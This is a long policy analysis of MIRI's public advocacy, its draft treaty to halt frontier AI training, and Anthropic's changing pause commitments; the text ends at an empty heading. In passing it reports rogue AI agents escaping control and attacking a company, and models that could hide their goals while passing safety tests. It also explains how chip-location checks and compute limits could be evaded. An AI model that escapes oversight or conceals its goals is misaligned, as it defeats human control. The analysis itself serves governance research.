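In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel that publishes daily news and commentary on AI, in writing and as a podcast. Stewart had been preparing an internal news digest for MIRI since 2024 and had experimented with a public version. The channel also covers jobs, privacy, robots and low-quality AI content. MIRI's *Announcing*, the post that introduced the channel, explains that MIRI hoped readers who came for these subjects would become more willing to consider its views on extinction.

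This approach is more conventional than Duleba's. A reader may follow StopWatch for weeks before learning why MIRI wants a halt, though MIRI need not soften its message, since it promised its writers' honest opinions on every subject. MIRI gave no readership figures in the announcement.

In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. Its website, *Do not accept*, presents seven statements about AI as terms and conditions that companies have signed the public up to. The first is that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control, and the site supports this with news reports of the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face that summer. MIRI planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to put up outdoor advertisements in New York.

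LessWrong user rcc (2026) supported the idea but doubted that the film would persuade anyone. In a 10 November post in *rcc's Shortform*, rcc pointed out that neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and that the film made viewers feel bad about human extinction, which most people already oppose, without explaining how superintelligence would cause it. Another user thought this was fine because many people already distrusted AI companies and had heard the idea that AI might kill everyone.

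If rcc is right, the film does not fit MIRI's theory of change very well. Duleba had argued that politicians would act only if they really understood the danger. A film that leaves out the explanation might still increase public pressure on them or send some viewers to the website, but it cannot give politicians that understanding by itself.

### Contacts with legislators

Until the end of 2025, Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers handled most of MIRI's contacts with policymakers themselves. Most of this work concerned the US federal government. MIRI also took part in the working groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for AI, where it tried to make the rules more relevant to misaligned systems. In late November 2025, Bourgon testified by invitation before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher of the governance team spoke to a United Nations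 scientific advisory board about how countries could check each other's AI development.

Duleba had accepted that MIRI might lose access by being so direct, but these invitations show that official bodies were still asking to hear from it eighteen months later. MIRI also reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026).

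The private remarks are the most direct evidence of influence on lawmakers, but they are weak evidence. MIRI reported them in a fundraising appeal without naming the speakers, and politicians are often polite to people who come to brief them. MIRI added that it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action. In April 2026, at a forum on the danger from AI, Senator Bernie Sanders said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". That was an exaggeration, given the Senate forum that Bourgon attended in 2023, but his remark suggests that the book had not put the subject on the Senate's agenda.

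### Whether MIRI changed opinion

Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares about the book received millions of views. In December 2025, MIRI also said that journalists now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence and that strangers seemed better informed about it. In 2026, however, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with Soares by describing a public that had moved on from the topic of extinction and was using AI to plan children's birthday parties.

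In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, which are a better guide than either impression, the share of Americans who listed AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by nine percentage points between April 2024 and December 2025. The book came out during this period, so it may have contributed.

A rough calculation suggests that MIRI's direct audience was too small to explain most of the increase. Nine percentage points of American adults is about 24 million people. If five million adults who had not listed AI before read the book or saw an interview, and half of them changed their answer permanently, that would be 2.5 million people, or about one of the nine points. These assumptions are generous, since many of the interview views came from people who lived in other countries, watched several interviews, or were already worried. MIRI could have had a larger effect through journalists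 and others who repeated its ideas, but so could anyone else warning about AI.

In autumn 2025, soon after the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence along with opinion polling. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the left and the right. The surveys cannot separate the effects of the statement, the book and better AI systems.

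The sharpest rise in attention came in September 2026, and its immediate causes are much clearer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation to control the pace of AI development. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) attributed the new alarm mainly to Coxon. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also traced it to the resignation.

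MIRI announced in a post called "Meeting the moment" that the global conversation on AI had begun. It pointed to Coxon's resignation, calls from company leaders and employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI.

MIRI may still have influenced some of the people involved. Hubinger was a researcher there before he joined Anthropic, and many others in the field first read the argument about extinction in Yudkowsky's writing. But that influence would come mostly from the research and community building MIRI did before 2023, so it would not show that the new communications team had succeeded.

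Some people doubt that MIRI or its allies were needed. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, noted that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the idea of dangerous superintelligence decades ago. Recent progress in AI might have led the Pope and the United Nations to speak about it without help from a safety movement. The films made the idea familiar, but they also gave people a reason to dismiss it as fiction. Serious endorsements may make it harder to dismiss. *Today might be my last birthday*, a forum post by someone who used to think governments could not be sane enough to intervene, lists the endorsements of MIRI's book among several things that now make it easier to get people's attention.

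MIRI could learn more by asking people about their views before and after they encounter its work. It has cited one such survey, taken around a talk Soares gave at Harvard, but people who choose to attend such a talk are unusually interested. A survey of a random sample just before and after the book's launch, with a question about where people had heard of the risk, would have been more useful. In December 2025, more than two years after it changed course, MIRI was still planning to recruit someone to measure which arguments and types of communication worked. When a potential donor asked how MIRI could tell which projects had achieved their goals, an employee called the book a clear success but gave no measure of its effects.

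The available evidence suggests that MIRI reached a large audience, won over some prominent people and had material ready when public interest rose. Events and company insiders did much more to cause that rise.

### Whether bluntness was the right choice

Wei Dai worried that visible progress in alignment would destroy the credibility of MIRI's campaign, and that the campaign's mistakes would discredit everyone else who wanted a pause. The events of 2026 did not test the first worry, because the most prominent news was about AI systems that had escaped control. This made MIRI's warnings look more credible, whatever progress researchers made elsewhere.

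The worry would become serious if AI systems grew much more capable for several years without a disaster. MIRI could reply, consistent with what Soares wrote in 2022, that its claim is about superintelligence and that good behaviour by weaker systems does not refute it. But that might not satisfy a politician who had risked a career on MIRI's warning, and the book's title rules out survival by luck. MIRI's bluntness makes its message memorable, so people would also remember an apparent error.

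There is little sign so far of the damage to others that Dai feared. The Future of Life Institute assembled its broad coalition only weeks after MIRI published a book with a very undiplomatic title, so well-known people were evidently still willing to associate themselves with the subject. A future mistake could still cause harm, particularly now that MIRI is advertising to people who may not distinguish it from more moderate groups.

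MIRI's best argument in 2024 was that many people privately agreed with it, but hardly anyone was telling policymakers plainly how bad the situation was. By late 2026, such candour was much less rare. An alignment leader at a frontier developer had publicly given a frightening number, and over a thousand AI company employees had backed a possible slowdown. MIRI still asks for more than most of them do.

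Coxon's example also suggests that the speaker may matter more than the tone. He was as blunt as MIRI, but he had worked inside the companies he accused and gave up a job to speak out. Yudkowsky had been giving similar warnings for two decades, so listeners could more easily attribute them to habit. MIRI cannot gain Coxon's advantage by changing its wording, but it can help people like him explain themselves. Its plan for 2026 to put more effort into supporting others who speak to their own audiences was a sensible step.

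MIRI's candour has also earned it some respect from its opponents. Matthew Barnett, who thought MIRI was wrong about almost everything important, began his criticism of its strategy by saying he appreciated how straightforward MIRI was, though this did not make him more willing to shut down AI development.

MIRI's other main argument is that compromise would produce laws too weak to matter. This is right if a single unrestrained project can kill everyone, because a treaty that stops nine projects out of ten may then only delay the disaster. The argument is weaker when applied to measures that prepare for a halt, such as giving governments the ability to monitor AI chips. A partial law like this could make a complete one easier to pass and enforce later.

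In practice MIRI does not reject partial measures. It worked on the European code, and its governance team wants to identify what governments could do now at different levels of political will. The team's researchers can offer these smaller steps while Yudkowsky and Soares insist publicly that only a halt will be enough. But legislators may see little reason to take the smaller steps, either because they believe the public message and think the steps are inadequate, or because they don't believe it and think the steps are unnecessary.

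## The halt that MIRI asks governments to impose

MIRI's central demand has hardly changed since 2023, though it has become much more detailed. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down all large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computing power. Yudkowsky said he might exempt systems trained only on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

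He also gave a rough idea of how long the moratorium might last. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, which would mean 30 years or more.

Yudkowsky's most unusual demand was that an alliance be prepared to attack data centres in countries that refused to take part. Most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and he agreed that such an alliance would be extraordinary, but he thought a plan that needed every country's consent had no chance.

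### The off switch

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI also made what it called a less dramatic request, for governments and AI companies to install an "off switch". This would let them stop frontier AI development later if they decided to, while MIRI kept trying to persuade governments to shut it down. The off switch would consist of international controls on computing power strong enough to halt any dangerous AI project, and procedures for using them quickly.

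In a draft agreement of November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team suggested steps that would help governments build the ability to halt AI development. Governments would start locating the world's AI chips, fund research on chips that can report what they are being used for, and set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. Someone who thinks MIRI is far too pessimistic could support all of this, since the ability to halt has few drawbacks unless governments use it. In June 2026 Anthropic endorsed a similar idea, writing in a statement quoted by MIRI that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

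Governments would struggle to know when to use the off switch. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous abilities. If developers have already trained a system that is dangerous to run, a ban on further training comes too late, and governments would have to control every copy of the system. The off switch may also stop working if a government builds it and then waits, because chips spread to more places every year. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six papers that its governance team took to a machine learning conference describes one about how states might lose the option to govern AI as they delay.

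### Limits on training and chips

The draft agreement is a full treaty text in fifteen articles, with commentary on each. Many of its provisions are modeled on treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

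The main limits apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before it is trained. The chip limit uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as its unit.

| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule |
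|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run below these limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| A group of connected AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation to train. By then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. Under the halt, people could keep using these models but could not improve them much.

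A developer who wanted to train a model between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show the technical body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

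The chip limit is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Companies could keep their chips and use them to run existing models while inspectors watched.

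New chips would be tracked from the factory. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the industry depends on so few companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

The 120-day deadline conflicts with the draft's appendix, which expects authorities to need up to two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A cluster of just under 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, so its owner could complete roughly six prohibited training runs in those two years. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters this small are hard to find. If negotiators kept the chip limit, they would need either a better way to find these clusters or more confidence that runs of this size are harmless.

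### How better algorithms would erode the limits

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continues, a dangerous ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to produce when the agreement begins would take 1/27 as much after three years, or about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

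| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time needed on 16 H100s | Largest cluster that would still need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks | Less than 1 chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | Less than 1 chip |

After three years, training a model with this ability would still legally require approval, but someone with 16 unmonitored chips could do it secretly in a month. Shortly after the fourth year, the training would take less than 10^22 FLOP and need no approval. Governments could keep lowering the limits, as Yudkowsky proposed in *TIME*, but by the third year they would have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

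To stop research that makes training more efficient, the draft restricts work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. It also bans funding, teaching and publishing the research it prohibits outright. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

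The technical body would also test models trained with permission to see whether the same amount of computing power was producing more capable systems. If so, its director could immediately lower the limits for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower.

Such tests would catch gradual progress more easily than a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. That reduction equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A comparable discovery during the halt could make the limits obsolete before anyone had measured its effect.

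### How countries would check on each other

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two governments could check each other's compliance, assuming that either might use all its resources to cheat.

A government first has to know where the other side's chips are. Inspectors could immediately count them and install cameras. Alternatively, a chip could prove its approximate location by how quickly it answered messages from servers around the world. It would sign each answer with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone who extracted the key could hide the chip's real location by sending the answers from somewhere else.

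Inspectors would next need to find out what the chips are doing. Under one method, a data centre keeps a record of all its work, and inspectors repeat a sample to check that the results match. They then work out whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a prohibited training run. But repeating the work means handing over secrets, so it would require a computing facility that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

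They were more hopeful about limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must exchange enormous quantities of numbers, while chips that are only answering users' questions mostly send text. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still run a model but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take only minor changes to existing technology if inspectors had access to the building.

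A government might get around these checks by dividing a training run among many small sites, so inspectors may have to watch small data centres as well as large ones. Another of MIRI's 2026 workshop papers examines how much this method threatens controls on computing power and suggests countermeasures.

A secret AI project might also use unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 1,000 of these, if they stayed hidden, could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in twelve days.

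Scher and Thiergart concluded that verification was probably feasible even at short notice if governments had the will, because inspectors with enough physical access could make up for missing technology. However, most of the methods they studied needed years of development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, found that researchers were unclear about how to combine such methods and had not examined many practical questions in detail. These gaps make it hard to be as confident as Scher and colleagues, who believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025.

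Delay has probably made verification harder. It is easier to tell whether someone is training a new AI system than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous, such as research on its successor. Scher and colleagues could largely set aside the problem of monitoring existing systems because those of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing such research very much. In September 2026, TC260, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity, wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" that included recursive self-improvement. If that is right, an agreement signed now would also have to control how people use existing models. The draft lets inspectors monitor this use, but Scher and colleagues did not know how difficult that would be.

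### Enforcement and states outside the agreement

The draft agreement is meant to discourage countries from staying out. Members could not sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members. Non-members could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member states. A member could leave after a year's notice, but only if it first gave up or destroyed its large chip clusters.

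Any state that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the agreement, could face what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. A state that used force would have to say publicly what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate.

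These rules would be hardest to apply to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Each could still monitor the other through its intelligence agencies, inspectors at declared sites, and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum. But if one refused to stop, the other could do little except threaten sanctions or force. The United States and the Soviet Union also had to rely on threats when they limited their nuclear weapons, but satellites can detect a missile silo more easily than a hidden training run.

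### When the halt would end

MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent. In its communications strategy, it wrote that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic. The draft has no expiry date, but it suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have a record of solving problems over many years and should agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments should be able to prevent misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project should do the development.

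It is unclear how researchers could build such a record during a halt. They could experiment on existing models, but not on the more capable ones where MIRI expects the worst problems to appear. This is a serious drawback for Christiano, who expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments on more capable models, and a smaller one for MIRI, which expects less from them.

Soares and Yudkowsky would go further than the draft and, as MIRI reported in January 2024, leave alignment to humans with enhanced intelligence. This fits their view of why alignment research is failing. If today's researchers cannot tell a good plan from a fatally flawed one, thirty more years might only give them time to become attached to the wrong plan. More intelligent researchers might notice the flaw, which is important if there is no second attempt.

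The main alternative is to have AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues object that early AGI might not be able to solve the problem quickly, while a more capable system would be more likely to succeed but also more dangerous if misaligned. Enhanced humans would avoid much of this difficulty because they would start with human motives. They might still be reckless or cruel, and greater intelligence would enable them to do more harm.

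If enhancement depended on changing embryos, the halt would also have to be very long, since a child conceived today would need about 25 years to become a researcher. Suppose the ban on research worked well and reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of 3 to 1.2. Over 25 years, that would still compound to a factor of about 95. An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take about 10^22, the level at which the draft stops requiring approval. A halt long enough for these children to grow up would need either an almost perfect research ban or much tighter limits on chips.

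### Whether China would join

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but they expected this to change once leaders understood the danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo last updated in October, collects statements that suggest Chinese leaders would at least discuss a halt. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which is close to what MIRI means by an off switch.

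The memo and a LessWrong post, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, are both good evidence that senior officials take loss of control seriously. The post reports that China's 2025 emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. But none of the officials in MIRI's memo proposes to stop AI development. Several call for a system of rules centred on the United Nations, whereas MIRI's draft gives control to two countries. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

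A halt also faces practical obstacles. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in June 2026, argues that neither government has an institution that combines the technical, security and diplomatic expertise needed even for a dialogue on AI safety. *Local detours on a narrow path* concludes that a similar treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI would probably struggle in China because it is based on a misunderstanding of how one-party states work.

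American consent may be just as hard to get. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They acknowledged that under their agreement the United States would give up this lead and China would gain a veto over the whole system. Those terms might attract a Chinese government that expected to stay behind, but they would be difficult to sell in Washington.

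### The danger of war

Responding to Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes, a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* wrote that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. Another pointed out that Israel had destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

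MIRI's draft reduces this danger by making China one of the enforcers, so the most likely targets would be weaker states or private groups. Yudkowsky also argued that countries should say in advance what they would fight over, because uncertainty about this had helped to start both world wars. In line with this, the draft describes when members may use force.

A mistake is still possible, because a state may attack on evidence it considers credible, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. If the United States wrongly believed that China had a secret project, the two countries could end up at war.

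### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Under their draft, officials could interview AI researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in their organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences, so officials might have to watch many more than 5,000.

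Both control and persuasion have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. In 1975, biologists agreed among themselves not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

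AI research would be harder to contain than weapons research because much of the knowledge is already public. A few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach, and Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies could miss them. The ban would probably work much better against large companies, which need money, staff and thousands of chips.

Critics also fear that governments would use these powers to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would see the halt as a sure loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a remote danger.

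### Lost benefits and a halt without end

Matthew Barnett objected to MIRI's strategy partly because he thought AI would most likely be very good for people alive today. The draft would preserve some of the benefits, since people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. But they would go without any gains in medicine, science and living standards that more capable general systems might bring.

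About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived at once and prevented all these deaths, a halt would allow 60 million deaths a year. By a rough calculation, a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, as many as a halt would allow in about 13 years. At MIRI's estimate of over 90%, the expected deaths exceed 7 billion, more than even a century-long halt would allow.

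The assumption about preventing deaths strongly favors AI, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. It also assumes that the halt would remove the whole risk. Still, the calculation suggests that Scher and colleagues are too quick to treat a 10% risk as enough to justify stopping for decades. The length of the halt matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, but far less to someone who gives much weight to future generations.

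The halt might also continue after it stopped being useful. The Executive Council would have to review the agreement every three years, but either the United States or China could refuse to relax it. Scher and colleagues say that leaders could choose a shorter halt if they later decided it was safe, and that planning for a long one keeps both options open. But their conditions for ending it are only suggestions, and experts could argue for decades about whether an alignment method would work on a system that nobody is allowed to build.

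## Changes of course that frontier developers promised in writing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published promises to change course, mostly about dangerous AI abilities or the behaviour of rivals. One of Anthropic's comes much closer to MIRI's case, because it deals with a world in which alignment is too hard to solve before somebody could build superintelligence. Any such promise raises four questions: what triggers it, who judges whether that has happened, what the company must then do, and how an outsider could tell whether it kept its word.

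### Anthropic's three scenarios

The promise appears in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay published the same month as Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. Anthropic thought that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and that nobody yet knew which. It divided this range into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" scenario without defining it.

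| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as training on human feedback, are already largely enough | Help bring about beneficial uses sooner and reduce near-term harms |
| Intermediate | A catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Near-pessimistic | Not defined | Possibly help direct collective effort into safety research, "halting AI progress in the meantime" |
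| Pessimistic | Safety is "essentially unsolvable" | Gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can stop dangerous AI |

MIRI's view in 2023 best fits Anthropic's near-pessimistic scenario, since Soares and Yudkowsky thought people could solve alignment eventually but not in time. Anthropic's response to that scenario is also close to what MIRI asks of governments. Anthropic said it might "pivot" to helping policymakers, but only if alignment turned out to be easy and the main dangers were social and political. MIRI turned to policy because it thought alignment was too hard to solve in time.

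Anthropic did not say who would decide which scenario the world was in, or by what test. It also did not plainly promise to stop training its own models. It wrote that in the pessimistic scenario "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", but "we" could mean the company or humanity. It gave itself the tasks of collecting evidence and warning others.

Anthropic's chief executive was more direct in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He added that he believed safe AI was possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a clear promise about the company's own conduct, but it depends on a change of belief, and he did not say whose belief counted or what might change it.

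### Why the pessimistic scenario is hard to recognise

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the signs of a pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot" and the worst scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed. A model that behaves well in every test might be safe or might be hiding its goals.

Good behaviour might reveal little about which scenario is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks the three scenarios equally likely, and that models would pass all their safety tests with a probability of 90% in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios and 45% in the intermediate one. If the models pass, the chance of the intermediate scenario falls from 33% to 20%, while the other two rise to 40% each. The good results make the pessimistic scenario more likely and don't help distinguish it from the optimistic one.

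Anthropic hoped to tell the two scenarios apart using interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. It wrote that this seemed "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible by other means. Its promise to sound the alarm therefore depends partly on the success of interpretability research. If that research fails, Anthropic may be in the pessimistic scenario without being able to show it.

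Anthropic also said that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign that the problem could not be solved. Such a failure would be hard to interpret, because a company could always blame poor execution and try again. MIRI had the same difficulty in 2020, when Soares could not say why its own programme had failed.

To guard against this, Anthropic said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists, which is sensible given how misleading good results could be. But it gives little guidance on what to do, because Anthropic also thought that studying the danger required large, advanced models. A company can therefore assume that alignment may be impossible and still train the next model to study whether it is.

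Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's existing models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. The report lists as a limitation that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The argument may be right about existing models, but it cannot show which scenario the world is in, because that depends on systems nobody has built.

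### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. The policy required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original rule, under which Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

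A rule that bars a company from proceeding without adequate safeguards against misalignment could have a large effect if alignment is hard, even without mentioning that possibility. If no adequate safeguards exist, the company has to wait, perhaps indefinitely, even if nobody has concluded that alignment is impossible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment, which Anthropic summarised as a promise not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, has the same summary. The details changed more than the commitment did:

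| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause training if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | An AI system's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically; written arguments replace tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reach the level below |
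| 3.0, February 2026 | The general commitment to pause disappears; promises to delay now depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for automated AI research |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged in the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen",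 but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, since a pause by one company would not prevent a catastrophe caused by another. This is partly why MIRI wants every country to stop. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. A pause by one company would also still help if it convinced governments that the danger is real, as Anthropic itself hoped to do in the pessimistic scenario.

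The old commitment already contained the exception that the rewrite made its starting point. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### When Anthropic now promises to delay

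Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's obligations then depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
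| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A close competitor cannot make such a case | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell which situation it is in | Use its best judgement |

The third row describes an ordinary race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A pause would harm Anthropic most in this case. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the main change similarly: Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

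The wording also puts the burden of proof on anyone arguing for delay. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to assume the worst about alignment until it had evidence otherwise. Now it has to slow down only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, who have good reasons to keep such evidence private.

The policy allows Anthropic to do more than it requires. Anthropic said it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026. A voluntary pause may be as valuable as one the policy requires, but nobody could have relied on it in advance.

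Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether its risk assessments are adequate and whether development should continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, trustees who help oversee the company, receive the decision afterwards. Both must explicitly approve it only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway. The company can also rewrite the policy that binds it, since the chief executive and the officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

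### How much an outsider can see

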